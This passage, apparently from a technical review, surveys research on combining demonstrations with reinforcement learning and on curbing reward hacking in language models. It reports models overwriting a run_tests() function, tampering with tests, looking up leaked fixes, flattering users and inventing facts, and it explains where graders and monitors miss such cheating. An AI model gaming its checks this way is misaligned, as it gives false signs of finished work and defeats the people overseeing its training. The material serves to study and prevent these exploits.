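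Of these methods, this one comes closest to teaching a strategy directly. However, the gain is in accuracy, and it could come from the policy solving more problems with strategies it already used.

### Newer methods and old baselines

Some later work still uses the weakened baselines from before the correction. In *MOER*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) report 44.1 for SFT and 48.2 for SFT-then-RL on the shared test bed. Those scores match the ones in the 2025 LUFFY paper on every benchmark.

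MOER gives the policy most or all of a demonstration's reasoning as a prefix, then shortens the prefix during training to a tenth of the reasoning. It treats the policy's completion, like the prefix, as off-policy, because the policy would rarely have reached that point by itself. If the completion gets the wrong answer, MOER substitutes the whole demonstration, so the guided example in each group is always correct. Without this substitution, the average score fell from 49.1 to 46.2.

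Zhong and colleagues present MOER's 49.1 as the best score among mixed methods. The runner-up, ReLIFT, scored 48.6, a difference smaller than the effect of one AIME problem. MOER's score is 7.9 points below corrected SFT-then-RL and 3.1 below corrected SFT alone, although different teams obtained these results.

MOER's lead over LUFFY was clearer in programming. MOER solved 38.3% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, while LUFFY solved 33.8%, and MOER's answers were about a third as long. The comparison did not include an SFT-then-RL run.

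Shi and colleagues run every method from the same SFT stage rather than borrowing scores from other papers. This makes their comparison fairer, but the SFT stage itself may still have been weak.

Reproducing a mixed method also involves choices that can affect its score. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* reports having to rewrite CHORD because CHORD's public code accepted only problems with whole-number answers. It also reports that, with just 128 demonstrations, HPT did better when the demonstrated problems were used for imitation but not for RL.

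### One attempt or many

Most of these scores measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Mixed methods sometimes look better on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

With 256 attempts per problem on AIME 2025, MOER and LUFFY both reached 66.7%, compared with 60.5% for SFT, a difference of about two problems. SFT was slightly ahead with 16 attempts or fewer.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. At each step, the researchers combined an RL update and an SFT update computed from the same parameters. The combination had a higher pass@k than the alternatives but a lower success rate on single attempts than either RL or SFT alone. It also preserved the model's general abilities about as well as RL did, while every recipe with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 percentage points. SFT-then-RL may therefore weaken abilities outside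 mathematics in ways that the corrected averages do not fully capture.

A higher pass@k could mean that the policy has kept more strategies, or that it applies one strategy less consistently and so gets more varied results. Telling these apart requires reading and classifying the solutions.

### Accuracy under a sound reward

In the mathematics experiments, a program compares the final answer with a known correct one, which Yan and colleagues expected to prevent most reward hacking. In their programming experiment, Zhong and colleagues removed the test cases from the prompts so that the policy couldn't exploit them. The comparisons therefore show which recipe solves more problems when cheating is difficult. They don't measure exploit rates, so a method that scores lower could still steer the policy better.

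The corrected results suggest that SFT-then-RL might reduce exploits by lowering their reward advantage. In the two-strategy model, an exploit that always passes has a reward advantage of 1 − *q*, where *q* is the honest strategy's success rate. If the Llama training rewards came entirely from honest solutions, that advantage would be about 0.4 at the start of RL after SFT, but more than 0.7 throughout the LUFFY and ReLIFT runs. However, SFT-then-RL has no demonstrations during RL to counteract the remaining advantage.

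Mixed methods do not necessarily counteract tampering either. With HPT's threshold of zero, one rollout that passes by tampering switches the task from imitation to GRPO, and HPT stops using the demonstration. ReLIFT would likewise stop collecting a task for SFT once the policy passed it reliably by cheating. SGPO reduces its guidance as unguided attempts succeed. If those attempts always passed by tampering and guided ones passed 60% of the time, its formula would set the guidance weight to zero.

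MOER could even teach the exploit. It keeps any completion that passes the checker, so one that started from the teacher's honest prefix and ended by tampering would replace a demonstration in training.

SRFT's imitation loss, by contrast, applies whether or not the policy's attempts pass. Its weight rises as the policy becomes more predictable, so it would pull the policy hardest towards the teacher if the policy had settled into tampering on nearly every attempt. With a grader that can be exploited, this pull might matter more than SRFT's 3.8-point deficit in mathematics, but the benchmark experiments did not test that.

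## Experiments that recorded which strategy was learned

In 2026, several research groups built small artificial worlds in which a program can identify which strategy the model used in each attempt. In the three such studies below, the model saw example solutions only before RL, so these studies show what RL does with strategies the model already knows. The evidence on demonstrations during RL comes from experiments with prefixes.

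### Choosing between two demonstrated methods

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to do arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with results that wrap around after 10. Each problem randomly renamed the numbers, which made the model's existing knowledge of arithmetic less useful. In *evaluation* problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a known number. In *inversion* problems, it received the result and had to find the starting number.

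Two methods work on both kinds of problem. *Forward* reasoning applies the operations in order, and *backward* reasoning starts at the end and undoes them. Forward reasoning is easy on evaluation problems, but on inversion problems it requires carrying an unknown through every step and then solving an equation. Backward reasoning is easy on inversion problems and awkward on evaluation problems.

The SFT data contained 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five operations. The solutions were all forward, all backward, or a random mixture. GRPO then trained each model on problems with six to nine operations and rewarded only correct answers. A simple rule-based program identified the method in each of the mixed model's solutions. The table shows accuracy on the longer problems after SFT and then after RL, in per cent:

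| Demonstrations before RL | Evaluation | Inversion | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 | 57.0 → 58.3 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 | 24.5 → 50.8 |
| Mixed | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 | 47.0 → 95.7 |

After SFT, the mixed model picked a method more or less at random. Within about 40 steps of RL, it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. When evaluation problems made up 90% of the RL data, about 90% of the solutions used forward reasoning, despite the even split in the demonstrations.

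The models that had seen only one method never found the other, although it would have raised their accuracy on half the problems by more than 80 percentage points. The KL penalty was too weak to explain this. With a weight of 0.05 and a reward gap of 0.83, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the better method by about 16 million. More likely, the models almost never sampled the missing method.

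Leaving a strategy out of the demonstrations may help a developer keep it out of the trained model, but a model that has read large amounts of public code already knows how to edit a test file. After honest demonstrations, it would probably still have two methods available, like the mixed model. RL could then train it to use whichever method passes more often on each task, which would mean honest repair on easy tasks and tampering on hard ones. This is consistent with Gui's finding that agents searched for leaked answers after an honest attempt had stalled.

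### When the better strategy is rare

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) controlled how rare a strategy was before RL began. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million demonstration games of a text puzzle. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player can use a key or a hammer. Normally the key works on 80% of tries and the hammer never does. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, and only the hammer works.

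The probability that the lock has changed rises to 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. If the player then has one try left, the hammer wins 57% of the time and the key 34%, so switching is better. The model chooses from a short list of actions, so the researchers could calculate its exact probability of switching without interpreting any text.

One experiment varied how often the games showed a switch after two failures, then used GRPO with 102,400 attempts per run. When the games showed a switch in 1 of 23 decisions that followed two failures, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. When they showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. RL even reduced the small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

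Whether a run learned the switch depended on its number of *successful groups*, meaning groups of attempts at one problem in which at least one attempt switched and won. The researchers could estimate this number from the starting model before any RL. A run had about a 10% chance of learning the switch if it could expect about 10 successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. With four to eight times the usual budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions, close to the 15.1 runs predicted from the expected number of successful groups.

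It also explains why very large groups did badly. With 256 attempts per group, the budget covered only 400 problems, of which about 20 would have a changed lock. Succeeding on all of them would still fall short of 35. Only 1 of 10 such runs learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 for groups of 4 or 16.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not use demonstrations during RL, but their count gives a rough idea of what demonstrations could add. With groups of four, one update covers 128 problems, about six of which have a changed lock. Adding a teacher's solution to the group for each changed-lock problem would bring the total past 35 within six updates. But each demonstration would probably affect the policy less than one of the policy's own successes. If the decisive token has a probability of 1 in 232, LUFFY multiplies that token's update by about 0.004 without shaping and 0.04 with it.

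The same reasoning applies to tampering that clean demonstrations have made rare. One clean run is weak evidence that tampering will stay rare, because puzzle runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes. The puzzle had nine rules like the one about the chest. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 learned to switch on some. In one run, the policy's probability of switching on one rule rose by 93 percentage points even though it had never tried the alternative tool there. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure, and a habit of tampering might spread across tasks in the same way.

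### Building new strategies from demonstrated steps

RL sometimes produces methods that were in none of the training examples. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a puzzle in which rules expand single letters into longer strings, and the model has to reverse the expansions until one letter remains. If the rules allow it to contract *ae* to *c* and *bc* to *a*, it can also contract *bae* directly to *a*. The researchers checked every step against the rules and classified it as a single rule, several rules in sequence (a *macro*), several independent rules at once (a *parallel* step), or invalid.

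The pre-training data contained only single-rule steps. During RL, the model had 256 tokens per problem, too few to solve the harder ones one rule at a time. The starting model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at this level within 16 attempts. Macros, which combine several rules into one step, became more common than single-rule steps after about 12,500 training iterations. By the end, the model was mostly reusing macros found earlier.

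Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits. Its SFT demonstrations removed one gate at a time. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to solve this way, and each solution contained at least one valid macro. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its RL problems had never required. It never correctly applied a structurally different shortcut that would have worked in 11 circuits.

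Krishnamurthy and colleagues found less invention during RL. When they chained several arithmetic problems together, RL helped only if the SFT data had already included short chains. The letter puzzle offers a possible explanation. Its pre-training data often showed one contraction directly after another. When the puzzle's researchers broke up these sequences but kept the overall share of contractions about the same, the use of macros and parallel steps did not increase in the same way. A developer who wants RL to build on a teacher's method may therefore need demonstrations that apply the method over several consecutive steps, not isolated examples of each step.

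The letter puzzle also had a leaky grader. It checked the format and the final letter but not whether each step was valid, so an invalid step could earn a reward if the answer came out right. GRPO kept invalid steps rare. They were much more common when the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, because imitation copies everything in a successful attempt. GRPO strengthens or weakens a feature according to

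share of successes with the feature − share of failures with the feature

If an invalid step appears in one of four successes and two of four failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is −0.25. GRPO then makes the step less common, while imitation still copies it from the success. GRPO protects only against unreliable shortcuts, however. Test tampering that always passes would appear only in successes, so the difference would be positive and GRPO would strengthen it.

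### Starting from part of a solution

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prefix guidance during RL in a method called PrefixRL. They collected 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. In the main experiments, the teacher demonstrations were therefore the student model's own rare successes.

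Each teacher solution was cut at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and the text before each cut became a prefix. This gave 3,000 problems with a prefix, which were mixed with the 1,000 original problems. The loss excluded the prefix, so training never directly raised the probability of the teacher's words.

A simple case from the paper's theory shows why this speeds up learning. If only one sequence of 30 yes-or-no choices earns a reward, a random policy finds it about once in a billion attempts. Given the first 29 correct choices, the policy succeeds half the time. It can then learn the earlier choices one by one, working backwards. Salimans and Chen's agent learned Montezuma's Revenge in a similar way. In the mathematics experiments, accuracy often stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then jumped.

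PrefixRL reached the same training reward as SFT-then-RL with half the computation, even counting the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy on the training problems without prefixes was more than three times as high, a gain of over 45 percentage points. On AIME 2025, single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Solutions by a different model, Qwen3-4B, worked about as well as the student's own.

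The SFT stage in this comparison used only one solution for each of 1,000 problems, while the benchmark comparisons used tens or hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. The Llama model had also been trained with SFT on a large set of reasoning examples before these experiments. The result is good evidence for using prefixes when solutions to hard problems are scarce, but it doesn't contradict the strong scores that SFT-then-RL achieves with plentiful data.

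### How the policy can drop the teacher's method

Setlur and colleagues also tracked strategies on two hard problems by searching solutions for characteristic keywords. For each problem, they trained a policy only to continue prefixes of a single correct solution. In one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about networks, and nearly 90% of the policy's continuations used it at the start of training. That share fell steadily, while the share using a strategy based on a theorem of Dirichlet rose from fewer than 2%. The same shifts appeared when the policy attempted the problem without a prefix, although it had never trained that way.

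The experiment shows that a policy can move away from a method that appears repeatedly in its prefixes. The paper's abstract also says that learned strategies often differ from those in the prefix. That claim is less well supported, because the experiment covered only two problems and identified strategies by keyword search, and a solution can mention a theorem without relying on it.

This is possible partly because the reward depends on the whole solution, including any point at which the policy abandons the prefix's idea and tries another. If the new idea succeeds more often, GRPO reinforces the switch. The policy also uses the same parameters with and without a prefix, so what it learns partway through a solution can affect how it begins one. Setlur and colleagues speculate that a policy that has backtracked is in an internal state similar to the one it has when it first reads the problem.

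In another experiment, the policy practised one problem with a related problem and its full solution in view. It learned to solve the practised problem within four attempts 63% of the time, compared with 18% after ordinary RL on that problem. It also solved the related problem 60% of the time, although it became only slightly more likely to produce the solution it had been shown.

This freedom helps a policy improve on a weak teacher, but it limits how much a prefix can steer the policy. In the bug-fixing example, if tampering passes more reliably than finishing the repair, RL will reinforce tampering even after an honest prefix, and the policy could start tampering on tasks without a prefix too. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested an exploitable reward.

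The paper's theory supports the same conclusion. Setlur and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any policy that is best on the mixture of prefixed and ordinary problems is also best on the ordinary problems alone. They present this as an advantage, because the prefixes don't distort the goal of training. But it also means that the prefixes don't correct a goal that rewards tampering. They could help against exploits only indirectly, by raising the success rate of honest repair.

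### A student with its teacher's habits

Imitation without RL preserves much more of the teacher's behaviour. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents by the actions they took on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. The actions included searching the repository, reading a file, editing and running tests. One agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had learned by SFT from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts.

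The student kept the teacher's full range of actions. Oderinwale used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much two agents' distributions of actions differed. It is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that don't overlap. The divergence between student and teacher was 0.25, the lowest of any pair. Different generations within a model family averaged about 0.52, and the same model in two software frameworks about 0.53. The student and teacher also shared their most distinctive pattern, which was to create a new file and immediately run a test.

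Both ran in the same framework, which probably explains some of the similarity but is unlikely to explain all of it, because several of the less similar agents used that framework too. A comparison with the student before SFT would have isolated the effect of the demonstrations better. The resemblance was also weaker when Oderinwale compared specific tool calls instead of broad types of action, with the student's attempts sharing only about 20% of the teacher's calls. And a category such as "edit" doesn't distinguish changing the faulty code from changing the test.

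In an earlier case, the Chinese company DeepSeek deliberately used demonstrations to change the form of a model's reasoning. It released two reasoning models in January 2025. It trained the first, R1-Zero, by RL alone. R1-Zero learned to reason well and check its own work, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained the second model, R1, with SFT on several thousand long solutions in a readable layout, then with RL. Some of these solutions were R1-Zero's own, which human annotators had tidied up, so the demonstrations partly served to make methods that RL had already found more readable.

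The demonstrations alone did not stop the model from mixing languages. DeepSeek's paper on the two models reports that the mixing persisted during R1's training, so the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy. The demonstrations seem to have contributed more to the readable layout, though DeepSeek changed several things between the two models.

### What RL revises and what it leaves alone

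These experiments suggest that the effects of demonstrations last longest in layout, vocabulary and tool choice, while RL readily changes which method the model applies to a problem. The likely reason is that RL acts on differences in reward. Two layouts or two ways of opening a file usually earn the same reward, so RL does little to move the policy away from the version it copied. Forward and backward reasoning earned very different rewards, and the mixture of the two that the model had copied from demonstrations disappeared within about 40 steps.

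The form of a solution also changes when it affects reward. In the letter puzzle, one-rule-at-a-time solutions were too long for the token limit, and RL replaced them with shorter ones. A developer could therefore try to predict what will survive RL by checking which features of the demonstrations affect reward. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. The coding student, for example, had no RL after SFT, so reward had no chance to change its habits.

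RL is likely to revise a model's choice between repairing a bug and tampering with a test, because the two methods have different success rates. Habits copied from the teacher could still affect exploits. A student that has learned to start by searching the source code may rarely open a test file, and so could go through a whole run with too few successful exploits for tampering to become common. Copied habits can also encourage exploits, since a few cheating demonstrations can determine the form that a later exploit takes.

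## Trials of clean demonstrations against exploits

A direct test would run RL on the same model several times in an environment with a known exploit, add a teacher's honest demonstrations during some of the runs, and compare the exploit rates. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a language model. Some of the closest trials use demonstrations only to set a target score, others use images and video and don't measure exploits, and others replace the teacher with another version of the student.

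### Aiming for the demonstrator's score

Many RL runs take their reward from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Such models can give very high scores to text that people would dislike. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations to remove the incentive to chase those scores. For each prompt, they scored a demonstration with the reward model and trained the policy to earn the same score. The new reward was

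−(score of the policy's answer − score of the demonstration)²

Suppose the reward model gives a good summary 4 points and a strange text that exploits the model 6. Ordinary RL favours the strange text. Under RCfD, if the demonstration scored 4, the good summary gets a reward of 0 and the strange text gets −4. RCfD uses demonstrations throughout RL but never trains the policy on their wording.

In one trial, a 7-billion-parameter model completed film reviews from their first ten tokens, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive reviews. Ordinary RL came close to the maximum reward, but the naturalness of its reviews, as judged by a larger language model, fell almost to zero. RCfD produced reviews that were about as natural as those from SFT and more often positive. A KL penalty also worked, but only after a search for the right weight.

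Another trial rewarded text to which a frozen language model assigned high probability. Ordinary RL produced repetitive passages with an average log-probability of −0.19 per token (about 83% probability), which is higher than that of human writing. RCfD's average reward stayed within 1% of that of the demonstrations.

The results for summaries of online posts were less clear-cut:

| Source of the summaries | Reward-model score | Average length in tokens | Judged naturalness |
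|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.80 |
| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL | 5.64 | 95 | 0.98 |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.97 |
| RCfD with a length target | 4.23 | 39 | 0.96 |

Ordinary RL did no visible damage here, so RCfD had little to prevent. The table also shows that matching the demonstrations' score does not ensure similar summaries. RCfD matched the score almost exactly, but its summaries were more than three times as long as the demonstrations. The lengths matched only after Rita and colleagues made length a second target.

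RCfD changes nothing when the reward is 1 for passing a test suite and 0 for failing it. An honest repair passes, so the target is 1. Passing attempts then get 0 and failing attempts get −1, which is the original reward minus 1. GRPO subtracts the group average, so every advantage stays the same. RCfD can discourage an exploit only if the exploit scores higher than honest work, and test tampering usually scores the same as a successful repair.

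### Training on real images and video during RL

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, trained image and video diffusion models directly on the examples during RL. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. Standard training adds noise to a real image and has the network predict what was added. The new method, DDRL, keeps this prediction loss alongside RL, much like the extra imitation loss for language models.

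Ye and colleagues blame exploits on how the usual KL penalty works. The penalty compares the policy with its starting model on the policy's own outputs. As RL moves those outputs away from anything in the training data, the starting model becomes a poor guide to what is normal. In one run with a strong penalty, the KL divergence levelled off, but the videos later developed unrealistic noise textures. Rudner and colleagues had found a related weakness in robotics, where the penalty held the policy to a reference model's guesses in unfamiliar situations. A loss on real data avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the starting model's predictions for strange outputs.

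One experiment compared DDRL with FlowGRPO, which uses the KL penalty, and DanceGRPO, which does not. Fifteen researchers judged pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced them. After 256 training steps, they preferred DDRL's videos to the original model's in 32% of comparisons and the original's in 16%, with ties in the rest. For the FlowGRPO and DanceGRPO runs, they preferred the trained model's videos in only 4% to 8% of comparisons and the original's in 32% to 84%.

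The main comparison stopped after 128 steps, because the competing methods deteriorated with longer training. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter model when it generated video from text:

| Training | Reward | Vote margin against DDRL, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0.408 | −22.9 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – |

DanceGRPO earned the highest reward but lost to DDRL in the vote. DDRL also won the vote against every alternative in the other seven settings, which varied the model size, reward model and task.

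This is good evidence that data during RL can protect quality under a faulty reward. It doesn't measure how often the model exploits the reward, since voters may prefer a video for many reasons. The main comparison also has no run that continued training on the same data without RL, so part of the advantage could come from more training on good videos.

An image experiment helps with the second problem. The model was rewarded for rendering text legibly, and the extra loss used only images from the starting model, so there was no better teacher to learn from. DDRL raised the text score from 0.566 to 0.823. The two competitors reached about 0.85, partly by producing simplified pictures with large, central captions. DDRL won the vote against them by 53 and 22 percentage points. The benefit must have come from preserving what the model already did, so a developer might get some protection from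 a model's own honest attempts, without a stronger teacher.

The theory behind DDRL promises more than the training runs could deliver. Ye and colleagues prove that, under the ideal objective, the probability of each output is proportional to

its frequency in the data × exp(reward/*β*)

where *β* sets the strength of the regularisation. An exploit that never appears in the data then has a probability of zero, however much reward it earns. But the proof relies on a transformation that makes further gains in reward count for less and less, and the training runs left it out. What remains is a reward plus an imitation loss, as in the two-strategy model, where tampering can dominate even though no demonstration tampers. That model ignores DDRL's rescaling of rewards, and a real run may stop long before it reaches the predicted balance.

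Data may not be necessary either. *GARDO* (2025) also trained image generators and found that an ordinary KL penalty on about 10% of samples was enough to prevent reward hacking. It chose the samples with the most uncertain rewards, as measured by disagreement between reward models. This suggests that a penalty for leaving the starting model can work in image generation if it is applied to the right outputs, contrary to what the DDRL experiments might imply.

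### A coding exploit and an anchor without a teacher

The clearest exploit counts come from an experiment that had no teacher. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The grader called a function named `run_tests()` but let the model's program supply its own version, so a program could earn full reward by defining one that did nothing. The researchers measured accuracy with separate, genuine tests. They counted an attempt as a hack if it both replaced the function with one that always passed and gave a wrong solution.

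Their method, persona-preserving regularisation, runs RL under a system prompt (general instructions placed before every task) that describes the model as a programmer. Meanwhile, a KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour without a special system prompt close to what it was originally. The idea is that a model has a default character that influences how it acts under every prompt, so protecting that character also limits what RL can change under other prompts.

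They compared this with a standard KL penalty under the training prompt, and with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt openly asks for the exploit. The hope behind inoculation is that the model will connect cheating with that request and stop when the request is gone. The table averages their results over four system prompts at test time:

| Training | Correct solutions | Hacks |
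|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with a standard KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

Both penalties eliminated almost all hacking, but only the new one kept the gain in accuracy. That gain was under five percentage points, and results varied by several points between runs. Correct solutions that also replace the test function don't count as hacks, so the hacking rate could understate how often the model replaces it.

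The penalties probably worked by keeping the model from discovering the exploit, rather than by outweighing the extra reward from using it. If honest attempts succeed about 40% of the time and the penalty weight is 0.05, the best policy under the standard penalty multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(0.6/0.05), or about 160,000. Even if the starting model cheated in only 1 of 10,000 attempts, that policy would cheat in about 94% of them. This calculation assumes a reward of 1 for passing and ignores GRPO's rescaling. The runs must have ended well before the model reached that policy.

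Zhao and colleagues similarly propose that their own method works by giving RL fewer opportunities to sample and reinforce the exploit. Their SFT experiments support this. In those experiments, the models were taught to cheat with explicit examples, so they didn't have to discover the exploit. The same kind of regularisation greatly reduced hacking under other prompts but left it at 74% or more under the training prompt.

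In a version of those SFT experiments closer to demonstrations, the researchers mixed the cheating examples with answers the original model had written under its default prompt. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 9.2%, compared with 10.7% for the KL penalty. Replaying a model's own earlier answers can thus limit how far hacking spreads to other prompts. It didn't remove hacking where training had taught it, and Zhao and colleagues did not test replay during RL.

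### Honest attempts under a different instruction

A developer can also use the policy itself to generate clean demonstrations during RL. In *recontextualization*, the policy generates its attempts under an instruction not to cheat. The developer then trains the policy on them as if they were responses to a prompt without that instruction, or to one that allows cheating. *Semi-on-policy RL* is much the same procedure. The attempts are off-policy data because the policy generates them under one prompt and is trained on them under another.

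Suppose, hypothetically, that a policy tampers with tests in 10% of attempts normally and in 1% when told not to. A group of eight rollouts has a 57% chance of containing at least one tampering attempt without the instruction and an 8% chance with it, so the instruction leaves RL far fewer exploits to reward.

A correct importance weight would undo this. A tampering attempt is ten times as likely under the ordinary prompt as under the instruction, so it would get a weight of ten, while each honest attempt would get a weight of about 0.9. The average update would then be the same as if the policy had never seen the instruction. Recontextualization can steer the policy only if the developer leaves out at least part of this correction, which was also necessary for learning quickly from a teacher.

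The procedure may also have less effect under GRPO than it seems to. If all eight attempts are honest and five pass, the advantages add up to zero, so the decision to repair the code, which all eight share, gets no net reinforcement. The policy learns which repairs work, but not to choose repair over tampering when it hasn't been told to. An imitation loss on the five successes would reinforce that choice directly. If a tampering attempt slips through and passes, the update still reinforces tampering under the ordinary prompt.

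The model must also keep following the instruction as training continues. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with plain GRPO hacked 49.8% of the time under its training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade the exploit. Recontextualization at that stage would give the model few clean attempts to learn from. The method is more promising early in training, while the model still follows the instruction.

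Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach and asks for the exploit during training. In the same experiment, the hacking rate after training ranged from 23.3% to 45.1% depending on the test prompt, with large differences between runs. Asking for the exploit also makes it easier for the model to find, which is risky if the model doesn't learn to use it only when asked.

### What developers have done

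*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used clean examples. In early experiments, the company's models often looked for published fixes to the bugs they were meant to repair. One agent had to fix an old version of pytest, a Python testing tool, and it installed a newer release and read the repaired code there.

Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples. The model reconsidered its faulty reasoning, rewrote the step where it had gone wrong, and then continued with the assigned task. The rewritten reasoning kept the original mistake recognisable and made the correction explicit. This resembles the older idea in imitation learning of correcting a student in situations the student reaches itself. Unlike a teacher's clean solution, these examples show how to respond to the temptation to use an exploit as well as how to avoid it.

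The examples went into *mid-training*, a stage between general pre-training and the final SFT and RL stages, rather than into RL itself. Xiaomi reports that the examples improved the model's alignment, but doesn't give exploit rates with and without them.

During the main RL run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts for both models in the series. Both also became better programmers. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the larger model rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and the smaller one from 48.7 to 65.7. The corrected examples can't take all the credit for the low hacking rate, because Xiaomi used several other defences:

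- Engineers removed leftover solutions, build logs and later code history from the environments, and blocked network access to published fixes.
- A separate agent searched the environments for exploits, and engineers repeated the clean-up until it found none that worked.
- A grading agent inspected attempts during RL and set the reward to zero when it confirmed cheating.

The last measure changes the incentive directly. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains four honest successes, four exploits and eight failures. Without the measure, the group's average reward is 0.5 and each exploit has an advantage of +0.5. With it, the average falls to 0.25, each exploit has an advantage of −0.25 and each honest success has +0.75, so even a model that had never seen a corrected example would learn to cheat less.

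The 2% figure also depends on what the grader could find. The grader that zeroed rewards examined groups with both passes and failures, so it would not have looked at a task on which every attempt cheated successfully. Xiaomi's dynamic sampler discarded groups in which every attempt passed, which would have kept those cases out of the update too. Each update used about 25,000 attempts, so even a 1% rate would mean about 250 confirmed hacks per update.

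Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a large language model released in 2025, by adding an imitation loss on hand-picked, high-quality data to the RL objective. The added loss was meant to keep the model from forgetting what the data had taught it and from specialising too narrowly in the RL tasks. Combining imitation with RL is therefore practical in a large model, but Kimi K2's training was not a controlled test of whether it reduces exploits.

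### When caution before RL seemed to backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a model close to its starting point during training before RL made later reward hacking worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model with Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting called *β* controls how strongly DPO holds the model near its starting point.

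They trained three versions with different values of *β*, then ran RL on school mathematics problems with three small reward models supplying the reward. To measure damage, they divided the reward and the model's actual accuracy each by its initial value, then added up the amount by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled accuracy over the run. Damage was 31.1 at the lowest *β*, 43.0 at the middle value and 145.8 at the highest.

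The experiment used preference pairs rather than worked solutions, and all of them came before RL, so the finding may not hold for demonstrations. The evidence for the effect is also weak. If it did hold for demonstrations, it would be a reason not to rely on a narrow, well-behaved starting policy.

Chance alone would put three settings in increasing order one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The penalty during RL also got stronger as *β* increased, so the runs differed in both stages of training. The damage measure also seems unstable. In the least conservative run, the normalised gap between reward and accuracy fell as low as −3 million, which suggests division by a number close to zero. The measure does not count negative gaps.

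The proposed mechanism also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high *β* makes the policy's answers less varied, which concentrates RL on the flaws in the reward models. But the three policies had nearly identical entropy before RL, between 0.81 and 0.82. The derivation in the paper's appendix is meant to prove that entropy falls as *β* increases, but it shows entropy rising.

The concern may still be valid, because a policy with few honest approaches has few alternatives to an exploit if those approaches fail. Testing this would require training on sets of demonstrations that differ in variety but not in quality, then putting each resulting policy through the same RL run.

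### Penalties and filters

Most experiments on preventing exploits use a *monitor*, such as another language model, that tries to detect cheating during RL. The developer can drop the flagged attempts from the update or give them a lower reward. Dropping an exploit prevents the update from strengthening it, while a penalty can also make it less likely.

A filter can also leave related behaviors in place. In Zhao and colleagues' environment, for example, a filter might remove wrong programs that replace the test function but keep correct programs that also replace it. RL would then continue to reward the replacement, and cheating would return if the policy stopped writing correct solutions. A penalty mistakenly applied to an honest solution discourages everything in it, because GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole attempt.

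*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation prompting with ways of penalising detected exploits. It used one environment in which a 4-billion-parameter model could overwrite the tests for its code, and another that partly rewarded flattery in medical conversations. Models trained with the best interventions performed about as well as models trained without the loophole, with no significant rise in hacking. Results varied between runs, and imperfect monitors caused difficulties.

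*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* added a third environment, in which a model writing biographies could earn reward by inventing facts. Better monitors reduced hacking in the medical and biography environments from between 70% and 100% to zero. No trial of demonstrations has produced results nearly this strong against measured exploits. Neither study lists clean demonstrations among the interventions it compared, so the two approaches have not been tested in the same environment.

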